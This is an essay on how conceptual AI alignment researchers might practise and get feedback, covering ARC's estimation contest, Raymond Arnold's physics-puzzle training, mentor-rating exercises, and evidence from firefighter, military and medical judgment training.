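John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, tried exercises aimed more directly at framing when he mentored MATS trainees in 2022. *MATS Models* describes one in which trainees take a concept such as stable equilibrium, find three examples unlike any they have thought of before, and use the concept to identify what might be interesting about each. In another, one trainee tries to turn an intuition into a precise conjecture while a partner keeps asking for concrete examples.

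Wentworth gives the example of a party host who wants ten people in one room on one night and so has to send them all the same time and place. The general idea is that a system can steer the world into a narrow range of outcomes only if its actions are consistent with one another. The trainee then writes this as mathematics and checks whether what can vary in the formula matches what can vary in the story. If the formula allows half the invitations to give a different date, it doesn't capture the idea.

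This check is quick and needs no expert, because the story shows where the formula is wrong. Wentworth tells the partner not to suggest ideas or argue about whether the claim is true, because it is easy to overwrite a vague intuition with a different one. The trainee therefore gets decent feedback on whether the formula expresses their idea, but none on whether the idea was worth expressing.

Wentworth also had trainees work together to list alignment strategies, how each would fail, how to patch it and how the patch would fail, much as ARC does. This version involves more framing than the contest did, because the trainees choose the strategies and look for problems that recur in many branches. Another exercise, on designing quick experiments, depended heavily on his own feedback. Trainees said they got a lot out of the workshops, but Wentworth didn't know whether the skills lasted or how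 often anyone would need to repeat the exercises. The trainees' reports are weak evidence that the workshops worked, since the therapists in Westra's traditional workshop still felt confident after losing much of what they had learned.

### Learning ARC's framing from the inside

David Matolcsi's experience at ARC, where he worked from October 2023 to January 2025, suggests that a framing is hard to pass on. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he recalls volunteering soon after he arrived to write a public explanation of the group's plans. He kept putting it off because he could never describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. By the time he left, he still had not managed it and had become very sceptical of the plans.

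The plans themselves were unsettled, so the teaching may not have been at fault. Matolcsi had objected, for example, that ARC hoped to explain everything an AI does while accepting that some facts have no explanation inside the AI, such as why "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". He couldn't see how ARC would decide which facts to treat this way. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had since changed its mind on a central part of this question and now had answers that were "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". Matolcsi had therefore correctly noticed a confusion, but the people best placed to tell him so took about a year to resolve it. An apprentice in this position can't easily tell their own misunderstanding from the mentor's.

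### From arguments to scores

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later work has moved towards problems that a computer can mark. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a growing collection of concrete technical questions about estimating what a neural network will do from its internal structure, without running it on lots of examples. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano calls the current programme a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, and thinks that if it is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

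In 2026 the group turned part of this programme into a contest, described in Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants receive the weights of a randomly generated neural network and must use limited computation to estimate its average output over random inputs. The estimate's squared error determines the score.

A network with a single neuron shows how a contestant could do well. Suppose the neuron multiplies its input by 2 and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is exactly 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. Averaging the neuron's outputs on 100 random inputs would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.12. The formula is more accurate and takes less computation, but nobody has an exact formula like this that stays fast to compute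 for deep networks, so contestants have to find good approximations.

Practice conditions are far better than in 2022. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, each team gets 50 scored entries a day, so contestants can change one thing, see whether the error falls, and try again. The score is also hard to dispute, although ARC warns that contestants could cheat the system that counts their computation. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) reports a prize pool of more than $150,000.

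But the conceptual work took place before the contest opened, when ARC decided that estimating the average output of random networks was a useful step towards predicting whether an advanced AI would do something catastrophic. Contestants don't need a view on that, and low errors won't show whether ARC was right. Even ARC hasn't settled the harder concepts. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its term for the kind of estimate it wants. It also says that ARC hopes to detect when an AI gets good results for the wrong reasons, but that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture.

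The contest also isn't mainly meant to train people. ARC describes its earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central" to its research. This time it encourages contestants to use language models as much as they like and doesn't require them to understand the resulting code, so a team could move up the leaderboard while its members learned very little.

ARC rewards understanding separately. AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) sets aside $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that most improves ARC's understanding of the problem. Entrants for this prize must submit a written explanation of their idea and should say which parts are guesswork. ARC's researchers judge these explanations at their own discretion, as they did with the proposals for guarding the diamond, rather than scoring them with a formula.

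## Solved physics puzzles as practice for unsolved problems

Contestants working on ARC's diamond problem needed an expert to say whether a counterexample worked. Someone who practises on a problem scientists have already solved can look up the answer. Raymond Arnold's *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) describes a training programme built on this idea, partly for alignment researchers. Arnold helps run LessWrong, an online forum that hosts a lot of conceptual alignment work. He bet that people can get better at confusing problems that give poor feedback by inventing exercises that give good feedback and doing many of them.

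Arnold took his first exercises from Lewis Epstein's *Thinking Physics* (1979), a textbook of short, mostly multiple-choice puzzles. They need little mathematics, and Epstein chose most of them because the obvious answer is wrong. In Arnold's version, the learner keeps thinking until they are 95% confident, then writes down a probability for every option before reading the answer key. That threshold roughly means they have no confusion left except a general worry about having missed something. Afterwards, the learner thinks about how they could have solved the puzzle better. Arnold graded himself partly on his answer but mainly on whether he had learned something new about how to think.

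### A hole in a hot disc

In one puzzle, "Expansion of Nothing", someone heats an iron disc with a hole in it until the metal expands by 1%. The learner has to decide whether the hole gets wider, gets narrower or stays the same. Stony Brook University's *Thermal Expansion* warns teachers that many people picture the metal spreading into the hole and answer that it gets narrower.

When heating expands the metal by 1%, the hole also grows by 1%. Suppose the hole is 10 cm across and the band of metal around it is 2 cm wide. A line around the middle of the band has a diameter of 12 cm, which grows to 12.12 cm when the line gets 1% longer. The band also widens to 2.02 cm, and subtracting that width leaves a hole of 10.1 cm. The tempting answer is that the hole shrinks to 9.98 cm, which would be true only if the middle of the band stayed where it was.

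Epstein reaches the answer faster by imagining a photograph of the disc enlarged by 1%, including the hole. He also considers a square hole, and imagines cutting the metal around it into square blocks, expanding each block and fitting them back together. One person who discussed the puzzle with Arnold wasn't satisfied with this, since real blocks would push against each other as they grew. He preferred to imagine the disc as many rings, each one atom thick. If every ring grows by 1%, the gaps between the rings also grow by 1%, which matches the expansion of the heated metal, so no ring squeezes another.

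Anyone who still doubts the answer key to the physics puzzle can test it by experiment. In a demonstration at the University of Maryland, a metal ball is slightly too big to pass through the hole in a plate until someone heats the plate. The supplied answer to Ngo's exercise about switching off an AI could not be tested this way.

A learner who was 70% confident that the hole would narrow would look for the mistake. They may have considered that the metal gets wider but forgotten that it also gets longer. They might conclude that they should try extreme cases, such as a ring of thin wire, which obviously gets bigger when the wire gets longer. An alignment researcher has no use for the fact about hot metal but might benefit from the habit of trying extreme cases.

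Learners can also take the wrong lesson from an answer key. Another of Epstein's puzzles shows a graph of speed with three squares above zero and three below, and asks how far the object ended up from its starting point. One learner put 90% on the answer that nobody could tell without a numerical scale. The answer in the key was that the object ended up where it started, and the learner felt cheated. The key seems right, because three squares forwards and three squares backwards cancel out, whatever distance a square represents. But the learner had been trying to guess what the author would count as correct, and getting better at that won't help with problems that have no author.

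### Three nested loops

Arnold's programme has three nested feedback loops. In the innermost loop, the learner solves a puzzle, checks the answer, reflects, and picks the next puzzle for what it might teach. In the middle loop, the learner checks whether they are getting better at such puzzles. In the outermost loop, they consider whether they are getting better at their job and which other exercises might help with it.

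A puzzle may take an hour and has a reliable answer key, but it takes months to see whether someone's work has improved, and there may be nothing to check it against. Arnold acknowledges this. He used the physics puzzles because they were easily available, and he expected to replace them with exercises closer to real work. His slogan is "the feedback loop is the primary product", meaning that learners should spend much of their effort on improving the exercises.

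An online series also called *Feedbackloop-First Rationality* puts the puzzles at the concrete end of a range and learning to make well-calibrated predictions about the outcome of one's plans nearer the fuzzy end. Arnold found it more promising to work from both ends at once. After a few puzzles, people at his trial workshops named a skill they lacked in their own jobs and tried to design an exercise for it.

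### Four right out of five

Arnold thought he could get significantly better at the puzzles in six to eight weeks, but he spent only two on them and put much of his effort into running workshops. He kept training separate from testing. For training, he recommends about 20 minutes alone on a puzzle, 20 with a friend and 20 discussing how to think about such problems. For testing, he worked alone and allowed himself several days per puzzle. After about a week's practice, he got one of roughly five test puzzles wrong. He believed he had improved significantly, but he missed his target of 95% accuracy.

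He explained the mistake by saying that he knew he was still confused about part of the problem, but answered anyway because he was exhausted and short of time. He had noticed his confusion, which is one of the component skills of conceptual work, but did not act on it.

Four right out of five gives a very imprecise estimate of his true accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99%. The score does make pure guessing unlikely, because someone guessing among three options would get at least four right less than 5% of the time.

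| True accuracy | Chance of exactly four right out of five | Chance of 59 right in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26% | Practically zero |
| 80% | 41% | About 2 in a million |
| 95% | 20% | 5% |
| 99% | 5% | 55% |

Showing that a learner is at least 95% accurate takes far more puzzles. The usual one-sided standard allows a 5% risk of passing someone whose accuracy is lower. A person whose true accuracy is 95% gets *n* puzzles in a row right with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 puzzles and 4.8% for 59, so the learner needs 59 correct answers in a row. If they make one mistake, they need 93 puzzles in total. Even someone who is right 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 puzzles without a mistake.

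At two days a puzzle, 59 puzzles would take almost four months. Arnold aimed for a perfect score on a handful of puzzles because a test of 20 would have taken too long. The learner would also keep learning during a longer test, so the accuracy being measured would change.

Even a precise score would not show improvement without an equally precise score from before the training. If practice raised someone's accuracy from 60% to 80%, a large gain, they would need to attempt about 80 puzzles before and 80 after for an 80% chance of detecting it. Several people could split the puzzles, but the result would then describe the group's average.

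### A randomised test across domains

Arnold proposed a better test, which he called a first draft of a fairly expensive plan. The organisers would choose several fields, as different as possible, that all have hard problems with known answers. Each problem would take a couple of hours to a couple of days. A large group would work through all the fields in random order over a few months. While working, they would record whether they expected their current approach to succeed or reach a dead end, and after each problem they would try to draw general lessons.

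The random order makes this a test of transfer. Suppose half the participants do physics puzzles and then look for bugs in computer code, while the other half do the same tasks in reverse. If those who start with physics find more bugs than those who start with code, something in the physics part must have helped, since chance differences in talent would tend to even out in a large group. Arnold also wanted a control group that skipped the programme, and a standard measure, such as an IQ test, at the start and end.

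A positive result could have other causes, such as people getting used to long, frustrating tests. A second control group could do the same problems without the reflection, which would show whether reflecting adds anything. Every problem in the experiment would have an answer, so even a clear success would not show whether the benefit extends to problems without one.

The experiment hasn't taken place. Arnold soon wrote that he was unlikely to run the full version in the foreseeable future, because his team wanted to focus on LessWrong, nobody had offered to cofound it, and most of the people he wanted as test subjects couldn't commit full-time.

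### Whether such practice transfers

One reader asked why anyone should do physics puzzles to get better at puzzle games when they could practise puzzle games directly. The reader added that if physics puzzles are meant for people whose own field has bad feedback, those people can't tell whether the training has worked. One reply was that general skills are more worth learning the more fields a person wants to understand. Another commenter said the controversial claim is that skills transfer to many very different fields. Arnold answered that weak transfer between fairly similar technical fields would be enough to matter.

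He later explained this by comparison with arithmetic. Learning arithmetic probably doesn't make anyone better at unrelated skills, but people can use it wherever it applies if they have also practised noticing where that is. He thinks that noticing confusion and considering more than one hypothesis work the same way. This is plausible, but the difficulty is then recognising when to use the skill. A learner who opens Epstein's book already knows to expect a trap, whereas a researcher gets no warning that a definition they have used for a month is confused.

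Arnold had someone review the research on transfer. A few things seemed to work, but mostly he found that nobody had run good experiments on the sort of training he expected to succeed. His own early attempts were not very encouraging. In *Raemon's Deliberate ("Purposeful?") Practice Club*, which uses his online name, he describes practising a video game about falling down a well for a month. He watched recordings of himself in slow motion, noted the cause of each injury and drilled individual moves. He felt he had picked up many small skills, but he didn't become reliably better at the game. He suspected his gains were smaller than the variation from tiredness.

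A video game offers endless repetition and immediate, accurate feedback, so the failure is a useful warning. Arnold had no teacher or established method, and a club member pointed out that he was mostly doing purposeful practice in Ericsson's sense.

Another member had beaten the puzzle game Snakebird and then tried Baba Is You, which is more complicated. The techniques transferred only partly. A friend helped with two or three puzzles, and the player realised that they kept starting with moves that seemed unavoidable but were wrong. Realising this helped them solve about five more. The example is tiny, but it fits Debatin and colleagues' view that training works when somebody finds the mistake a learner keeps making.

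### The objection from early science

The most serious criticism in the comments on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* was that feedback loops suit engineering much better than young sciences. An engineer has a goal, a way of checking how far away it is, and a way of getting closer. In a young science, people don't yet know what they are aiming at, and much of the work is coming up with possibilities nobody had considered.

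The critic's example was Charles Darwin, who boarded the *Beagle* assuming, like almost every other naturalist, that species were permanent and had been created separately. The idea that species change wasn't among the hypotheses he could have tested, so it is hard to say what feedback would have led him to it. Darwin did use feedback in his geology, where he predicted what rock formations would look like before he reached them. The critic accepted that this may have helped him notice details that others missed. But in a physics puzzle someone has already found the right question, and finding the right question is the hard part of early science.

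The critic also thought that an emphasis on feedback could do harm. Early scientific work often requires someone to stay confused for years about something they can't yet explain clearly, which is unpleasant and makes it hard to get funding. People who feel they must have checkable answers will be tempted to settle for the nearest concept already formalised, or to avoid such topics. The critic noted that the books in which Darwin and Sadi Carnot founded their fields contain almost no mathematics. Alignment seemed to be at the same stage, since researchers have no precise, agreed meaning for "intelligence", "agency" or "deception".

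A second critic agreed that pursuing quick feedback was closer to being a cause of alignment research's problems than something the field lacked. In the critic's experience, people who tried to practise with quick feedback ended up working on trivial problems, such as simple video games or toy problems that scientists had already solved. This probably made them better at other trivial problems.

Arnold answered that he was talking about training people, and agreed that nobody should choose their research questions by how good the feedback is. He thought researchers were already doing this without his help, by drifting towards machine-learning experiments that let them show they had done something real. The main alternative was to pick a direction, explore it for months or years, and hope they had good taste. He wanted to offer something better than either. He also stressed that physics puzzles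 were inadequate, and said he would probably give up if he hadn't found much better exercises within six months.

The distinction between training and research answers the charge of harm reasonably well. A pianist who practises scales doesn't start performing them at concerts. But the training would also influence who stays in the field, and the people who enjoy it may be those who most dislike unresolved confusion. The distinction doesn't answer the other half of the objection, because the puzzles still give no practice in finding questions. Arnold thought the two critics could devise a worthwhile exercise for early science if they spent a day on it. That would be a fair test, but the discussion ended without such an exercise.

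The second critic also offered a counterexample to their own view. Michael Faraday, who discovered how to generate electricity from magnetism, had excellent feedback from his experiments and was also very good at finding the next question to ask. So quick feedback and good taste can go together. But this example supports Arnold less than it seems to, because Faraday's feedback came from experiments on the unsolved problem itself, and solved puzzles can't replace that feedback.

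### Exercises closer to research

Other exercises also have known answers but use problems closer to research. One suggestion, from a discussion of how to practise alignment research, was to read only a paper's abstract, try to answer the paper's question, then compare the attempt with the full paper and note improvements or disagreements. There are plenty of papers to use, and the learner can compare answers immediately and see a whole method instead of just the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

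Someone who knew only that Cullen and colleagues wanted to find out whether argument mapping improves reasoning would have to choose a test and a comparison group. They might plan to compare the seminar's students with other students in general. They would see that they had forgotten to control for motivation when they read that the researchers had mostly recruited students who couldn't get a place in the seminar.

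Most abstracts reveal the result, so a partner could black out everything after the question. A published paper is also a less reliable answer key than seeing whether a ball passes through a hole, because its method may be poor or its conclusion false. This problem is worst for conceptual papers, where the learner can only compare one argument with another. The paper also supplies the question, so the exercise trains people to answer questions more than to find them.

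One reader of Arnold's post suggested guessing a paper's citation count with the authors' names and the date removed. This comes closer to judging which questions matter, and the feedback is instant. But citations measure popularity, so a learner could get very good at predicting what is fashionable instead.

In the exercise in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, participants have to roll a ball down a ramp so that it lands in a cup. They can measure anything they like and do practice rolls if they stop the ball at the bottom of the ramp, but they get only one complete run to test their answer. This is meant to resemble the situation with advanced AI, where the first serious failure might leave no second chance.

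A solid ball that rolls down the ramp without slipping puts two-sevenths of its energy into spinning. Someone who calculates its speed from the height of the ramp, assuming that all the energy goes into moving it forwards, would get a speed about 18% too high and put the cup too far away. Measuring the speed at the bottom of the ramp would expose the mistake in time. The exercise is good practice in looking for hidden assumptions, but like Ngo's insect study, it works properly only once for each person.

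Reconstructing how scientists resolved a historical confusion would come closest to conceptual work. In the preface to *Thinking Physics*, Epstein tells readers that they will cover in hours what took Galileo, Newton and others centuries to master, which is possible partly because he has already picked out the right questions. A harder exercise would withhold those questions. For example, Epstein mentions that people once thought heat was a substance and later explained it as the motion of molecules. A mentor could give learners the evidence available in 1800, including Count Rumford's observation that boring a cannon seemed to produce heat without limit, and ask them what was wrong with how people then usually thought about heat.

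Almost everyone who might do this exercise learned at school that heat is molecular motion. They would remember the answer and then find reasons for it that felt like discoveries. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A mentor could instead use obscure episodes from sciences the learner has never studied, but would have to prepare each one carefully, and each would work only once.

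Even an unfamiliar episode gives the learner a hint. Because the mentor chose a puzzle that somebody had already solved, the learner can assume that an answer exists and that the evidence provided is enough to reach it. Matolcsi couldn't assume either when ARC's plans didn't make sense to him.

Marking would be difficult too. Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine in 1824 while still treating heat as a substance. He would have failed an exercise marked only on what heat is, although his result became a foundation of thermodynamics. A mentor would have to judge whether a learner's wrong theory was productive, so the exercises would still need an expert.

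### Workshops and years of study

Arnold returned to the project after about six months. In *Rationality Research Report* (2024), he says it took him 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at the physics puzzles, and that the practice was exhausting and used up the best hours of his day. He began looking for skills that people could learn in about a week and settled on planning, which meant thinking of several plans, estimating the value of each, and giving up a favourite when another looked ten times better.

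He tried this with MATS trainees in a one-day workshop on the physics puzzles and in individual sessions with three of them. He also experimented with graduate-level science questions and with finding a bug in a small program without running it. As a benchmark, he chose a set of confusing, hours-long problems from several fields. He worried that he would teach to his own test, and hoped that other people would write questions in fields he knew nothing about. Those questions would test him better than puzzles from the same book, but he reported no results from such a test.

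At a later three-day workshop, participants spent the first day on puzzles with clear answers, the second on big open problems in their own lives, and the third on their ordinary work. One person who discussed the workshop with Arnold doubted that planning moves in Baba Is You resembled useful planning in real life, and said it would be convincing evidence if people made progress on problems they had been stuck on for a long time.

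Arnold replied that after about six months of dedicated practice he almost never felt stuck on problems that looked impossible. He admitted that this was weak evidence, because it is easy to be deluded about whether an approach is good. Six months earlier, he had also written down a prediction that gave only a 10% chance that he would suggest to a colleague, in the week before it came due, that they make several plans and pick the best. He did so several times that week. This is decent evidence that the habit lasted, which many workshops lack, but it isn't evidence that his colleagues' plans got any better.

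After a year, in *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, he described the most important skill he had been trying to learn as "metastrategic brainstorming", which means thinking of ways to make some progress on a problem that looks hopeless. It is a sensible skill for a conceptual researcher to want, but it is very different from predicting what happens to a hot disc.

In a later discussion of whether people can practise thinking, one commenter who supported the idea could name only two people who had gone from unremarkable to reasonably impressive through some kind of deliberate practice and training: the MIRI researcher Nate Soares and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. The commenter said that both had followed a similar path, and not by accident. It took perhaps one or two years of full-time effort spread over three to five years, about as much as a degree. They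 had to learn difficult technical material and keep admitting when their plans wouldn't work.

Two successes that one person remembers are weak evidence for the method. We don't know how many others studied as hard and stayed unremarkable, and people who persist for years may differ from those who stop, as with the violinists. "Reasonably impressive" is also a colleague's opinion. But if the commenter is right about the time it takes, Arnold's two weeks and his three-day workshops were much too short to test it. Even his randomised experiment, which would have lasted a few months, could then have missed the effect. A fair test would have to follow people for years and compare them with equally determined people who spent that time doing research.

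## Learning to match the judgment of a mentor or an expert panel

Epstein's puzzles come with an answer key, but he had already chosen the questions. A learner who wants to practise choosing questions can use an experienced researcher's judgment in place of the key. The learner makes a judgment, compares it with the expert's, and tries to come closer next time. Some alignment mentors recommend this, and military and medical trainers have tested similar methods.

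### Rating research ideas

Olah, a machine-learning researcher known for studying what happens inside neural networks, wrote his exercises to develop "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good problems. In the first exercise, the learner lists some research ideas and a mentor they respect rates each from 1 to 10. If the learner still disagrees with a rating after thinking it over, the two discuss that idea.

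Olah points out that a real test of an idea often takes months. A mentor can rate a page of ideas in an hour, and this faster feedback is worth the loss in accuracy if the mentor's mistakes are mostly random.

Suppose a learner prefers mathematically complicated methods, but simpler methods win 70% of the time. If the learner tests three pairs of methods and goes with the majority, they have a 78% chance of discovering that simpler methods win more often. Suppose a mentor then judges 101 pairs, picking the better method 70% of the time and making only random mistakes. Each verdict has a 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 probability of favouring the simpler method, so the learner can infer little from any one of them. But the majority of the 101 verdicts will favour simpler methods about 95% of the time, so the learner does better with the mentor than with three real results.

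If the mentor also likes complicated mathematics and prefers the complicated method in 60% of the pairs, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. The learner would then be much better off with the three results.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, recommended a stricter version in 2025. Before meeting their mentor, the learner writes down questions and predicts the mentor's answers. They then ask the questions, and when an answer surprises them, they try to find out what the mentor considered that they hadn't. Nanda also suggests restating the mentor's reasoning in one's own words and asking what is missing. He compares a mentor's answers to the labelled examples used to train a neural network, and doing one's own research to much slower trial and error.

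Nanda ranks research skills by how quickly feedback arrives. People learn within minutes or hours whether they have written and debugged an experiment properly. Feedback on how well they understand the field's concepts takes days. It takes weeks to learn whether they chose the right next experiment or were right to abandon a direction, and months to learn whether they have good ideas. He advises newcomers to start with the skills that get fast feedback and to take their first project ideas from a mentor or a published paper.

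This advice is sensible for someone who runs experiments, but conceptual researchers have few fast skills to start with. Nanda counts noticing one's own subtle confusions as a slow skill, and the skill he considers slowest is similar to choosing what to work on.

Both men work in a field where experiments eventually reveal a mentor's mistakes, such as overrating an idea that fails when somebody tries it. In another of Olah's exercises, learners use the same kind of feedback by waiting until other people try an idea the learners have had, then comparing the result with their own prediction. In conceptual work, a mentor may never get such feedback and may pass on the same mistake for years.

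### An example with five ideas

Suppose a learner and a mentor independently rate five ideas for conceptual alignment research.

| Idea | Learner | Mentor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that a perfectly rational AI would accept correction under certain assumptions | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Write a formal definition of "deception" | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Look for a hidden assumption in a well-known argument that AI systems will seek power | 7 | 7 | 0 |
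| Compare how philosophers and programmers use the word "agent" | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Collect cases where two common definitions of "goal" give different verdicts | 4 | 8 | −4 |

The learner's ratings are on average 1 point higher than the mentor's, which may only mean that the learner is more generous. Subtracting that point from each difference leaves 3, 3, −1, 0 and −5. The collection of cases, which the learner ranked last and the mentor ranked first, is therefore the best idea to discuss, because its difference of −5 is the largest.

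The mentor might explain that nobody can tell whether a formal definition is good until they know which cases it has to handle. This also explains the low ratings for the theorem and the definition of "deception". The learner can then ask which cases any formal proposal has to handle, which is more useful than knowing that their ratings were off by 4 points.

In Nanda's version, the learner also predicts the mentor's ratings. If they predicted an 8 for the collection of cases, they already understood the mentor's view and disagreed with it, so the two should discuss who is right. If they predicted a 4, they probably missed the mentor's point.

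The two sets of ratings differ by an average of 2.6 points, ignoring direction. If that gap falls to 1 point on a new list a month later, the learner has certainly learned something about the mentor. But they have become better at choosing ideas only if the mentor is right to prefer cases to theorems, and the ratings contain no information about that.

### How well experts predict results

We can check how good experts' ratings of machine-learning ideas are by testing the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started with 43 ideas that experts had already rated, 19 written by people and 24 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model. They randomly assigned the ideas to researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out. Other experts then rated the finished projects without knowing whether a person or the model had written the ideas.

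Before anyone carried out the ideas, raters gave the AI-written ones an average of 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human-written ones 4.8. Afterwards, the AI-written ideas averaged 4.1 and the human-written ones still averaged 4.8. The first raters had therefore overrated the AI-written ideas, and adding more raters like them would probably not have helped. For individual ideas, the ratings before and after were mostly only weakly correlated, perhaps partly because the later ratings were also noisy.

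In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested expert judgment against published results. They showed 25 researchers pairs of ideas from their own specialities and asked which would do better on a set of standard tests. Five researchers judged each pair, and the majority was right on 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Counting only the best performer on each topic, chosen afterwards, raised the figure to 60%. The experts often picked ideas that involved complicated mathematics but didn't work, so the mentor who likes complicated methods is a realistic worry.

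Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which is only a little more than chance. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, because each toss helps to decide what the majority is. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the researchers shared a mistaken view. The pairs were also deliberately difficult, and with only 45 of them, the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

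Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 29 of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Without the training, it did about as well as chance. So it learned patterns from real outcomes that most of the experts hadn't learned from years of experience.

People could practise on the same material by predicting which of two ideas won and then checking the result. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) assembles 11,488 such pairs from 724 public leaderboards, so there would be plenty of exercises. A learner in machine learning could use this answer key to become better than their mentor. Nobody can assemble an answer key for conceptual questions, where a learner who copies the mentor perfectly will only be as good as the mentor.

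### ShadowBox training

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed a method of learning from experts who aren't in the room. The learner reads about a realistic emergency, and the story stops at several points to offer a choice of actions, goals or things to watch. They rank the options and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and compare the panel's reasons with their own. Hintze found that 14 newly promoted fire officers who trained this way for a day scored 86.9 on the last scenario, compared with 73.6 for 15 officers who worked through the same scenarios without seeing the panel's answers. He didn't adjust for how good the officers were at the start.

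*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes a version of the method designed to teach American troops to deal with civilians without making enemies. One scenario involves calming a crowd after Marines have accidentally fired into it and injured three children. Participants completed four scenarios and, after each decision, wrote down what they had missed that the experts had noticed. Klein and Borders measured how often a participant's first choice matched the panel's.

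| Group | People | Time | Match on first scenario | Match on last scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines who saw the panel's answers | 29 | About 3 hours | 46% | 59% |
| Marines who didn't | 31 | About 3 hours | No significant difference from the other Marines | 44% |
| Soldiers who saw the panel's answers | 30 | 47 minutes | 48% | 58% |

Each scenario had only three or four decisions, so the Marines' gain of 13 percentage points comes to about half a decision per scenario. That is a decent result for three hours without a teacher. Writing down reasons doesn't seem to have produced the gain on its own, since the Marines who saw no answers also wrote down their reasons. Klein and Borders put the advantage over those Marines at 28%, although their averages imply about 34%.

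Klein and Borders describe the assignment as random, but everyone who saw the panel's answers was at one base, while about half of the other group was at another. They found no difference between the bases. The soldiers had no comparison group, so they may have improved just by getting used to the format.

A bigger problem is how Klein and Borders chose the experts. They started with eight and dropped five who didn't see gaining civilians' trust as a goal. They preferred experts who did because interviews with 41 police officers and military personnel suggested that this approach distinguished those who were good with civilians. But if they had kept all eight, the five might have determined the majority answers, and the same exercise could have raised Marines' scores by teaching them to put security first.

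Klein and Borders acknowledge that they didn't measure anyone's performance on the job. They also scored only the participants' choices, not their reasons. So we know that people can quickly learn to match a panel's choices, but not that the Marines became better at handling civilians.

Klein and Borders describe a precedent from 1950, in which Benjamin Bloom and Lois Broder had students think aloud while answering multiple-choice questions. Strong students who didn't know an answer ruled out the options that seemed wrong, while weak students skipped the question or guessed. The researchers then gave the weak students records of the strong students' thinking and left them to work out how their own thinking differed. The weak students' test scores improved. The scores measured correct answers rather than agreement with the strong students, so the weak students had become more accurate as well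 as more like the strong ones.

A mentor could easily copy the format. They could write a short argument about AI systems, list four objections, and ask several researchers to rank the objections by how much each weakens the argument and explain why. The researchers would need to do this only once for any number of learners to use their answers. That would be valuable in a field with too few mentors, but the exercise would still rely on the panel being right.

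### Scoring answers by the experts' votes

Medical schools face a similar problem when they test judgment in cases where even good doctors disagree. The script concordance test gives a student a case, a possible diagnosis and a new piece of information. The student rates how the information changes the diagnosis, from −2 (almost ruled out) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (almost certain). In the usual scoring, described in *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008), a panel of doctors answers the same question, and the credit for an answer is the number of doctors who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

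Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, give the example of a 63-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. Students must judge how learning that she had dental work a month ago should affect a doctor's suspicion of a brain abscess. Suppose that out of 18 doctors, ten answer +1, five answer +2 and three answer 0. A student's score is the number of doctors who gave the same answer, divided by the number who gave the most common one, so +1 earns full credit, +2 earns 0.5 and 0 earns 0.3.

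The same case has two more questions, about whether using an oestrogen cream affects the chance that she has had a stroke and whether a normal brain scan affects the chance that a cancer has spread to her brain. The credits for all three questions, based on invented votes, might be as follows.

| Question | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abscess, given the dental work (votes 0, 0, 3, 10, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
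| Stroke, given the cream (votes 0, 4, 10, 4, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Cancer, given the normal scan (votes 5, 10, 3, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average credit for always giving this answer | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

A student who answers 0 every time gets 53% without reading the case, because doctors on both sides of a disagreement sometimes choose the middle of the scale, while very few choose the ends. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) found the same problem when they reanalysed a real test in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*. Students could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2, and someone who answered 0 to everything would have outscored most of those who used the scale properly.

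That test had a panel of only eight, so Lubarsky and colleagues checked three others with panels of at least 15. Answering 0 throughout would have earned 52% or 53% on each of them. This was below the average for real candidates, but on one test it was slightly above the medical students' average of 51.6%. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the trick. Removing most of the questions whose most popular answer was 0 would have made the trick much less effective on that test, but those questions test whether doctors can recognise irrelevant information, which is a skill they need.

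A learner who practises with this kind of scoring may unintentionally learn to hedge. If researchers voted on how much an objection weakens an argument, "somewhat" would usually be a safe answer. But a few objections refute an argument completely, and recognising them is an important part of conceptual work.

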